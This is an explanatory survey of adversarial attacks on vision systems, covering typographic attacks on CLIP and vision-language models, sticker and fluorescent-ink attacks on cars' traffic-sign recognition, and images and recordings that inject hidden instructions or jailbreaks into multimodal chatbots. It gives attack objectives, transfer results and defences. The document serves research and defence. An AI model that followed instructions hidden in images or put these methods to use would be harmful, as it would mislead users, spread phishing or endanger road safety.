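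The writer Gwern Branwen replied that these were attacks "only in the most generous interpretation possible", and that reading the text was to the model's credit. Branwen argued that a bare class name is a poor prompt. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" is a breed of dog in one set of pet photographs. A few words of context, such as "A photograph of a", can make the prompt clearer. After following Branwen's links to demonstrations, Shah reported that better-worded captions significantly reduced the effect.

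On the other side, OpenAI called the results "absurd classifications", and Goh and colleagues compared them to the Stroop effect, in which people name the colour of a word's ink more slowly and make more mistakes when the word spells a different colour. The researchers gave CLIP the same task, where the only correct answer for the word "red" printed in green ink is "green". CLIP cannot slow down when a question is hard, and its error rate was very high.

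Later experiments support Shah's guess about what the model represents. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, put misleading words on pictures and trained simple classifiers on CLIP's internal summary of each one. At the last layer, one classifier identified the written word more than 99% of the time. Another identified the object, with accuracy that improved gradually through the layers. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, show two examples in which CLIP distinguished the depicted object from the added text. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes an instruction with the picture and can embed either the object or the text. Instructing it to ignore the text made it more accurate on pictures with a misleading sticker.

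CLIP often has the information it needs to name the object. Whether its answer is wrong depends on what somebody wanted to know, but in some uses it is clearly wrong. Hufe and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that other researchers had adapted to classify skin lesions. When they wrote the wrong diagnosis on the pictures, its accuracy on one melanoma test fell from 84.1% to 62.1%. It may be accurate to say that a picture shows a melanoma and also that it shows the word "benign", but calling the lesion benign is an error.

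### Sticky notes and newer models

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) built a larger test from real photographs. Nine people took 1,162 pictures with their own phones, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, some of which are relevant to driving, such as "no left turn". The researchers also made two more versions of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the note's colour and one with the word put back in a computer font.

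The models chose between two answers, the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%. For 99 models of CLIP's type, the researchers averaged 32 captions for each answer, such as "a photo of a clock". Branwen had recommended this sort of context, but the handwritten word still cut accuracy by 26 points on average. The computer font cut it by 36 points, so digital imitations of these attacks somewhat overstate the effect of real notes on models of this type.

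Twelve larger models that reply in text were asked more directly which of the two entities the image depicted. The word "taxi" on a note does not depict a taxi, so it is hard to argue here that both answers are true.

| Model | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, the version used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
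| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The LLaVA models all use the CLIP encoder in the first row, yet they do better than it does alone, and the one with the largest language model does best. This is probably because they receive embeddings of separate patches of the picture as well as, or instead of, CLIP's single summary, so information about the object still reaches the language model. Size alone does not guarantee robustness, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored only 71.0%. When Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with an encoder that had been much more robust to the notes on its own, the resulting model was no more robust and did worse on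 other tests. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question made little difference.

Scores depended heavily on the training data. Ten models with the same CLIP design, trained on different collections of web pictures, scored between 68% and 92% with the word visible. One collection gave 88.7% unfiltered, but only 71.2% after its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to keep the pictures that best matched their captions. That filter probably favours pictures that contain the words of their captions, and so trains the new model to recognise written words too. Some models trained on very little data scored about 74% whether or not the word was visible, presumably because they had never learned to recognise written words.

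GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have since had several successors, and the more recent results measure slightly different things. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) report open models' scores on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) answered 70.1% correctly, InternVL3.5 (14 billion) 53.1% and Gemma 3 (12 billion) 48.2%. Some of the missed questions may have been hard even without the misleading text, so these scores cannot be compared directly with those on the sticky notes.

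İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested how newer commercial models read, without trying to make them mislabel anything. Each picture held two overlapping texts, one in thin outlines and one in soft shading. At full resolution, people read both texts completely in 96% of pictures. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the outlined text but got the shaded text right in at most 1% of pictures, even when told where to look. When the researchers shrank the pictures until the outlines disappeared, the same models read the shaded text at least 93% of the time. A person who checks a picture for misleading words may therefore not see the same words as the model.

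### Choosing better words

The words on the sticky notes were unrelated to the objects beside them, but an attacker can choose words more likely to mislead the model. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, used the model itself to choose them. In one version, the attacker asks the model for the category most easily confused with the real one. In another, the model also generates a description to support the false label. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance what will mislead the model, but must be able to query it.

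Using the same word to attack many pictures at once would soon attract attention. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, describes an attack that spreads words over a group of images without repeating any. The attacker then can't rely on a single effective word such as "trash" and has to match words to pictures.

The text does not have to name the false answer. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) extends the dollar-sign result to other unrelated text and to logos, which models associate with objects because pictures on the web are full of branding. The attack searches for effective combinations, some of which reached a success rate of 100%. Up to 90% of the effect carried over to models not used in the search. A filter that looks for the names of wrong answers would miss these attacks.

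### Switching off the parts that read

If a few parts of CLIP process written words, a defender could switch them off. Hufe and colleagues looked for them among the attention heads, the components that move information between the patches of a picture. CLIP's encoder also has a class token, which collects information from the patches and becomes the embedding of the whole picture. The researchers added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured the share of the class token's attention to the picture that fell on the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. The written word became easy to recover from the class token only after those heads had acted.

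Their defence, Dyslexify, ranks the heads by this score and goes down the list, stopping each head from writing to the class token if that improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words. The search ends before accuracy on ordinary pictures drops by one percentage point. In the smallest model, it switched off 8 of 144 heads. The researchers also adjusted the chosen heads gradually, and the attack weakened as these heads attended less to the picture. This is more direct causal evidence than the original study of neurons offered.

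On a set of 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes, the defence raised one model's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0%. On the melanoma test, it recovered most of the loss, raising accuracy from 62.1% to 81.4%. But the defence also made the first model worse at reading. Its accuracy at picking the word in a picture from a short list fell from 65.8% to 35.5%. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the benefit of being able to read text.

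A simpler defence did better than Dyslexify on the paper's main benchmark. Software found and blurred the text in each picture before CLIP processed the picture. For one large model, accuracy under attack was 46.7% with no defence, 68.8% with Dyslexify and 79.6% with blurring. Blurring has to run on every picture, while Dyslexify has to switch off the attention heads only once.

Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, which they thought infeasible because an attacker cannot compute a gradient for the choice of a word. But attackers can search without gradients, as in the logo attack, and could run the same search against a model whose reading heads are turned off. The published gains therefore apply to attackers who do not know about the defence or adjust to it.

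Liu and colleagues find the heads differently, by testing random directions in each head's output for a link to text, which takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. On the same 1,000 photographs, their method averaged 71.7% over five CLIP models, against 67.0% for Dyslexify with the same small amount of data. They then switched off reading heads in the encoders of seven vision-language models, and the average gain on RIO-Bench ranged from almost nothing to 1.7 points. Hufe and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, since Dyslexify protects only the class token and models that use the separate patches can still receive the word through them.

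People also want these larger models to read menus, forms and road signs, so a defence that stops them reading would often defeat their purpose. *QuISE* proposes to edit out only what is irrelevant to the user's question. That should deal with an "iPod" note when somebody asks what fruit is in the picture. It would be less help when somebody asks what is in a bottle whose only label is false, because the misleading text is also the most relevant part of the picture.

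## Altered traffic signs, in the laboratory and in commercial cars

In 2017 researchers found that a classifier could mistake a stop sign with a few stickers on it for a speed limit sign, although a human driver would still stop. The press reported that self-driving cars were easy to confuse. The stickers that worked best were black and white blocks without words, so this attack, unlike the note on the apple, does not depend on the model's ability to recognize text.

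At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States now sell cars with cameras that recognise road signs. Researchers can therefore test these attacks on commercial cars, and have found that most of the attacks fail.

### Making a pattern survive distance, angle and light

A pattern computed for one picture usually stops working when the camera moves, because distance, light and printing all change the pixel values that reach the model. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building such changes into the search for the pattern:

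maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′))] over x′, subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

Here x is the original object's appearance, x′ the altered one and y* the label the attacker wants. Each t is one set of viewing conditions, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, drawn at random from a range the attacker chooses. E is the average over those draws. The first expression is the model's average log-probability for y* across all the conditions. The second limits how different the two versions look, on average, under the same conditions. At each step, the computer draws new conditions, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern.

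Athalye and colleagues used this method, called expectation over transformation, to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, and a turtle in only 2. They also found that making an attack work across a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, which is one reason physical attacks tend to be visible.

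Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, developed a similar method for road signs at about the same time. Because an attacker cannot repaint the background, the researchers confined the changes to chosen areas of the sign, shaped to resemble graffiti. They penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and averaged over both real photographs of signs and simulated conditions.

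The researchers tested the stickers on two classifiers they had built, with full access to the weights. In the laboratory test, they photographed a real stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The first classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photographs, though sometimes narrowly. At one position, the scores were 37% for the speed limit and 31% for the stop sign. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, filmed while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The attack on the first classifier succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. The second classifier classified the sign as an 80 km/h limit in 80% of the laboratory photographs, and the attack succeeded in 87.5% of its drive-by frames.

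Neither test used a car's own software, and the researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the share of images classified as the intended speed limit fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that no application needs a classifier of cropped signs. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene and then classify it. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker study. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that a detector's boxes fit the sign so loosely that the pattern lands in a different place within each box and fails to fool the detector.

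*Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs* (2017) claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector, not that it was impossible. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method fooled the detector YOLO. A detector is only one part of a car, however, and *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues that researchers should include the car's tracking, planning and control software when they evaluate these attacks, and judge them by outcomes such as collisions.

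### Four cars on a car park roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the cars were among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

Wang and colleagues studied hiding attacks, in which a patch on a real sign stops the car from recognising it. Three published attacks of this kind had already worked outdoors on models other than those used to build them: RP2, which is Eykholt and colleagues' method extended to detectors, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the original researchers had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with their advice. The cars' models are secret, so the team computed each attack's pattern on two public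 detectors, which gave six altered versions of each sign, and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars.

The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They drove towards each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times for each combination of car, sign and pattern. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. A car should display a stop sign before passing it, but a speed limit on passing it, because the new limit applies from there and the cars display it only then.

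| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Does the car remember a sign that has disappeared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign, and both did so in all three runs. The stop-sign function of that one car failed completely, and the researchers caused this without any access to the car's software. The other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. In the original papers, the attacks had succeeded against unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average.

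The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest rate, at 18.9%, yet it hid the stop sign from the second car. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, but it failed against all four cars here, even though it had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

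### Cars that remember signs

To find out why the success rate was low, the researchers parked each car in front of a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorisation.

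With such a memory, the car stores a sign after recognizing it once, so an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose that a car examines 20 frames on its way to a sign, and that an attack's success in each frame is independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames has a 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 12%, of hiding it in all 20. An attack that produces a false sign in only 10% of frames has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 88%, of working at least once.

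A car could also combine its frames in other ways. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, expected cars to take a majority vote. The same two attacks would then do as follows:

| How the car decides | Real sign hidden in 90% of frames: chance that the car misses it | False sign seen in 10% of frames: chance that the car accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| From one frame | 90% | 10% |
| By majority over 20 frames | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
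| By remembering any recognition in 20 frames | 12% | 88% |

Every row uses the same models and patterns. The share of frames in which an attack works measures how often the model fails. Working out how likely the whole system is to fail, meaning that the car misses the sign, also requires knowing what the car does with its frames.

Real frames are not independent, since consecutive ones show almost the same view in the same light. If all 20 frames succeeded or failed together, the chances in the last row would go back to 90% and 10%. The true values for a car with a memory probably lie in between.

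Memory cannot explain all of the rooftop results. The first car showed no such memory but resisted all six patterns, and the only two successful attacks were against a car that has it. The detectors in some of these cars must have recognised the altered signs most of the time, perhaps because these detectors differ too much from the public ones the researchers used to compute the patterns. Wang and colleagues say only that memory "might be" a major factor.

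The low speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The slower car has far more chances to recognise the sign, so some attacks that failed on the roof might succeed on a street.

### Scoring attacks by what the system does

Few researchers can borrow four cars, so Wang and colleagues also proposed formulas that estimate a system's failure rate from tests on a model. They divide the distance d from which the detector can recognise the sign into n equal stretches and measure the attack's success rate in each. These rates are f₁ to fₙ for a hiding attack and g₁ to gₙ for an appearing attack, which produces a false sign. A car moving at speed v needs a time t to store a sign, so it gets d/(vt) chances on the way, or k = d/(nvt) in each stretch. The estimates are:

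SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − g₁)ᵏ × (1 − g₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − gₙ)ᵏ

SysHA is the probability that the hiding attack works at every opportunity, and SysAA is the probability that the appearing attack works at least once. If there are five opportunities and each attack works in 50% of frames, SysHA is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and SysAA is 96.9%. The usual score would be 50% for both attacks.

The simplest case, which Wang and colleagues used when they presented the work, has two stretches of road. If an attack never works on one stretch and always works on the other, its success rate by the usual average is 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern would always fail, while an appearing attack would always succeed.

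They then printed the three published hiding attacks, put them on stop signs outdoors and tested each one at up to 30 metres against the model it was designed for.

| Attack | Average share of frames in which it hid the sign | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 has a high average because it hid the sign in nearly every frame taken from beyond 20 metres. Between 5 and 10 metres it hid the sign in only 10% of frames, so the car has a good chance of seeing the sign just before reaching it. The estimate also depends heavily on t, the time the car needs to store a sign, which the researchers knew only to be one second or less. At 30 mph, their formula gives RP2 about a 15% chance of success if t is one second and about 2% if it is half a second. The table averages the results over t from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph.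 The formulas multiply the chances as if they were independent, so they probably make hiding attacks look somewhat weaker than they are.

The new scores can reverse a ranking. When the attacker had full access to the model, SIB's hiding version worked in about three times as many frames as its appearing version, but the hiding version has the lower system score, at 45.1% against 87.6%. Some refinements also matter much less under the new scores. One published technique for making false signs work at more distances raised RP2's average success by 22% but its system score only from 98.2% to 100%, because the cruder version would almost always have fooled a car with a memory.

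The 2017 stickers made a classifier mistake one sign for another, so they belong to neither kind. Wang and colleagues did not test such attacks on the cars. The result would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory, a question they leave to future work.

### False signs that people take for something else

Appearing attacks should work well against cars that store the signs they detect, and later work supports this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to produce pictures that look like logos or street art but that detectors identify as road signs. An attacker could print one on a billboard, a shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

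They tested the attack at three levels. First, they filmed the printed patterns at different distances, angles and times of day and ran detectors on the footage. The average success rate was 83.3%, although for stop signs it fell to 47.8% at night. Second, they drove two production cars of different brands past the patterns ten times in each situation, clearing the car's memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of runs. Third, they tested whether a car would brake, but only in a simulator. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs. It never stopped for the patterns from two earlier attacks. The researchers attributed this to range, because the car's detector recognised the SIB pattern, for example, only from close up, too late to affect the car's decision.

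The 97%, like the 6.67% in Wang and colleagues' study, applies to what the cars displayed. A driver can ignore a 5 km/h limit that appears on the dashboard of a fast-moving car. The danger is greater in a car that adjusts its own speed to the signs it recognises.

Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought they were looking at a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one, and 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. The researchers also left single features of a stop sign out of the image generator's prompt. Without the word "STOP", only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but detectors still reported one 82% of the time. These detectors depend more on shape and colour, unlike CLIP, which was misled by the word on the note.

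A single false detection is not always enough to stop a car. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues dressed simulated pedestrians in shirts with a red flower, altered so that a detector would see a stop sign. When one such pedestrian stood by the road, the simulated car's driving model detected stop signs an average of 18 times per run, compared with 10 times when the shirt was plain. The car did not make a full stop for a false sign in any of the ten runs. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of the pattern and walking along with the car, stopped it in 5 runs out of 10. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that the false signal has to last. The car in their simulator evidently handles signs differently from the production cars with a memory, so the difficulty of this kind of attack can vary between systems.

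The pattern may have contributed little. Two walking pedestrians with an ordinary picture of the flower stopped the car in 3 out of 10 runs, and two in plain shirts stopped it in 1 out of 10. Ten runs are too few to distinguish these rates with confidence.

### Ink that shows only under ultraviolet light

A sticker affects every passing car for as long as it stays up, and someone may notice and remove it. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) painted signs with fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow. An attacker could switch the lamp on for one car and off for the next.

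The researchers used a Tesla Model Y only to record video with its cameras. They ran the video through detectors and classifiers on a separate computer, so the success rates describe those models and not the Tesla. They say they mainly assessed the AI component and leave the complete vehicle to later research.

In dim light of 200 lux, the ink made two detectors report a false stop sign in more than 98% of frames and hid a real sign in 88% to 92%. At 3,000 lux, the false sign still appeared in 83% to 90% of frames, but the ink hid the real sign in only 26% to 31%. Wang and colleagues tested their cars at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, the light of a sunny afternoon and about ten times as bright as the brightest ink test. The ink seems to be a threat mainly in the evening and at night, and the lamp has to stand close to the sign.

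Other recent attacks were tested in conditions less like those on a road. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a success rate close to 80% for patches along the edges of signs when the attacker has the model's weights. The researchers photographed small signs printed on A4 paper and gave the pictures to classifiers.

### Defences for the model and for the car

Defences, too, have mostly been tested on the model alone. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that can prove that no patch of a given size would change its answer. The defence covers parts of the picture with one or two blank squares, in 666 arrangements, and has the classifier label each version. Any patch of that size fits entirely under at least one of the squares. If the classifier gives the correct label every time,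 no such patch can change the result, whatever it looks like and wherever it is.

Signs are a hard case for this method, because a square in the middle hides the digits, and a limit of 30 then looks like 50 or 80. With an ordinary classifier, the proof worked for 4.8% of test pictures. Saxena and colleagues raised that share to 60.0% by training the classifier on pictures covered by the same squares. The defended classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

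The proof covers a single square patch that fills at most 2.4% of the picture, and the researchers added their test patches digitally. Real stickers can be much larger. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers attached two printed bars to a real speed limit sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They photographed it from four distances and gave the pictures to four models. A new training method raised correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16. The researchers had computed the bars using other models, so the attack was not adaptive.

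How much such gains help on the road again depends on the car. Wang and colleagues point out that if a car remembers the signs it has detected, a defence against hiding attacks has to restore the sign only once during the approach, so even a modest improvement could be enough. But a defence against false signs has to work at every moment.

Yuan and colleagues suggest using a detailed map of real sign locations as a defence outside the vision model. A car could then reject a stop sign that is not on the map, or obey one that its camera has missed. If a sign was put up after the map's last update, the car still has to rely on its camera.

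## Images and sounds that carry hidden instructions to a language model

An altered road sign can make a car misread the sign or miss it, but a model that replies in sentences can produce any text, so an attacker can try to dictate what it says. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues did this in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), using pictures and recordings that a user shares with a chatbot.

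### A user who passes the instruction on

In an indirect prompt injection, a model reads a web page or an email and follows an instruction that a third party has put there. This can happen even to a chatbot with no internet access, because its user can give it an image or recording that contains the instruction. An attacker could email a picture as part of a marketing campaign, include one in a job application or send a voice message, then wait for the recipient to ask a chatbot about it. The user is the victim of such an attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

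Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's weights but can't see or influence the conversation. They tested two open models, LLaVA, which accepts pictures, and PandaGPT, which also accepts sound. They first tried writing the instruction in the picture or speaking it in the recording, which didn't work on either model. They also considered searching for a picture whose embedding matched that of the instruction, but the models' embeddings of pictures and sentences are too far apart. A match would also have wiped out the picture's own content, so the chatbot couldn't have discussed it.

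The usual gradient search did work, with a sentence in place of a label:

minimise L(f([P(E(x + δ)); emb(q)]), y*) over δ

Here x is the picture, δ the change to it, E and P the encoder and projector, q the user's question, f the language model and y* the text the attacker wants. The model writes one token at a time, so the attacker adds up the loss over the tokens of y*, computing each token's loss as if the model had already written the earlier ones correctly. The attacker doesn't know q, so has to guess likely questions.

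One altered picture and one altered recording made PandaGPT reply with a phishing message. The researchers called their second use of the method dialogue poisoning. A chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each reply:

second reply = f([first question; picture; first reply; second question])

If the model's first reply contains a promise to follow an instruction, that promise becomes part of the input for later replies, and the model tends to follow the instruction in them too. LLaVA kept talking like a pirate, and PandaGPT kept mentioning Italy after receiving an altered recording. Both could still answer questions about the picture or sound. The attacker has to control only the first reply. Whether the effect lasts depends on how well the model follows instructions and keeps track of a conversation.

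A developer could filter out the marker that opens a user's turn so that an attacker can't forge a message from the user. This filter wouldn't stop a promise that appears as the model's own words. But the user can read that promise in the first reply, so the attacker would need subtler wording to keep the attack hidden.

These were proofs of concept, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues report no success rates. In their examples the user opens by asking for a description, so the examples don't show what happens after an unexpected question. They also set no limit on the size of the changes, some of which look like image-processing faults, and left smaller changes for later work.

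### Replacing the scene the model describes

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, did set a limit, and they gave the attacker a different goal. Instead of making the model write a particular sentence, they tried to make it respond to one picture as if it were another. The attack divides both pictures into the same grid of patches and brings their embeddings together, patch by patch:

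maximise the average over i of cos(eᵢ(x + δ), eᵢ(t)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here, t is the target picture, eᵢ is the embedding of patch i as the language model receives it, and cos is the cosine similarity, which CLIP also uses. If every patch matched the target perfectly, the language model would receive almost no information about the original picture.

The researchers tested 469 pairs of pictures on Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They asked it separately what the main object was, whether the target object was present and whether the original object was present. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the target, answered yes to the second question and answered no to the third. They repeated the test on an older model, Qwen2.5-VL.

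| Budget | Qwen3-VL confirms the target | Qwen3-VL, complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL confirms the target | Qwen2.5-VL, complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

At 4/255, no pixel value in the picture changes by more than 1.6% of its range. Attacks on video needed even smaller changes. With a limit of 1/255, where each value can only stay the same or move by one step, 70.3% of 128 altered videos made Qwen3-VL confirm the target, and 35.9% led to complete replacement. The videos and pictures came from different collections, which may account for part of the difference.

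Such small pixel changes can alter the meaning of a whole scene because their effects add up, as they do in attacks on classifiers. In an older classifier, they could only move a picture into another category, but in a vision-language model they move it towards an embedding that the language model can describe in detail and answer follow-up questions about. This attack aims to change meaning, but it uses small pixel changes instead of the visible content that semantic attacks usually rely on.

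Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar also tried the older method of making the model produce a given text, in this case the target object's name. Its rate of complete replacement stayed around 24% for pixel changes between 4/255 and 16/255, while their method reached 72%. The older method did best on the question used to build the attack. When asked for a free description, the model usually didn't make the target the main subject of its answer, and it often still confirmed the original object. This suggests that Bagdasaryan and colleagues' pictures might have worked less well if the user had opened with something else.

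Making a model describe a picture wrongly is much easier than making it give a chosen description. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports attacks on the image encoder alone, which holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four models tested. With a perturbation budget of about 13/255, at least 93% of altered pictures made each model give a description that no longer matched the original. The share that produced the attacker's chosen description ranged from 2% to 41%.

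Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar found many descriptions that fell between failure and complete replacement, mixing the original content with the target. They call this semantic fusion. At 4/255, 42.4% of the pictures made Qwen3-VL confirm the target but did not pass the other tests. In one example, the researchers altered a film clip so that the model would describe a different video, of somebody peeling a potato. The model described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but placed the action outdoors, with the woman and the watermark from the film. Its answer when asked for the main object was "banana", which was in neither video. Even an attack that counts as a failure can mislead users, because these descriptions are coherent and lack the garbling that might warn them something is wrong.

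The researchers say their budgets measure only how much the pictures must change to replace the meaning. They had the model's weights, fed in the pictures at the same resolution used to build the attack, and did not test whether the changes survive compression. On another model, LLaVA-1.5, the search did not converge in the time allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol graded all the answers, and nobody checked its grades against human ones.

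### Pictures built on one model and used on another

The weights of most leading commercial models are secret, so an attacker has to build the picture on open models and rely on it transferring to the commercial one. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured how well attacks transfer between ordinary classifiers. With a budget of 16/255, a basic iterative attack fooled the classifier it was built on with 99.6% of pictures, but fooled seven others with only 7.5% to 36.5%. A more recent method fooled those seven with 46.3% to 84.6%.

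Image jailbreaks seemed to almost never transfer between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on more than 40 open models. They searched for single pictures that would make a model comply with a wide range of harmful requests, and used another model to score how harmful and useful the replies were. Each picture worked on the model it was built for, but almost none worked on any other. This held even when two models shared an image encoder or a language model, and when the researchers built the picture against eight models at once.

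Schaeffer and colleagues tested near copies of a model to find out how similar two models must be for an attack on one to work on the other. When models started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data, a picture built on one raised the score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original. The picture had no effect on a copy trained in two stages rather than one. Attacking eight near copies together brought the score on a ninth close to the maximum, unless the ninth was the two-stage model. An outsider is unlikely to have eight near copies of a commercial model. The researchers said they had failed to find transferable jailbreaks but did not claim that none exist.

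Pictures altered to make a model mistake one scene for another now transfer well to models they weren't built on. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built such pictures using three open CLIP encoders, without querying the models under attack. With pixel changes of up to 16/255, the pictures succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. On six of these models, the average fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255. In August 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on five newer models. Success rates averaged 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

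An attacker can use the same pattern of changes on every picture instead of searching for a new one each time. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a pattern that steers any picture towards a chosen target on commercial models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had listed such patterns as future work.

The different goals probably explain much of the contrast with Schaeffer and colleagues' results. Image encoders learn to recognise much the same things, so a change that makes a photograph look like a market to several CLIP encoders is likely to do so for others. A jailbreak has to control what one particular language model writes, through embeddings whose effect depends on that model's training. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) supports this account with an experiment on classifiers, in which changes to the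 input pictures transferred from one classifier to another but changes to a classifier's internal representations hardly did, because each model represents the same pixels in its own way.

Jailbreaks that do not depend on a gradient search may give different results. *PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of attacks that combine pictures and text, reports higher success rates against Claude Opus 4.7 (21% to 61%, depending on the category) than against its predecessor, Opus 4.6 (0.7% to 17%).

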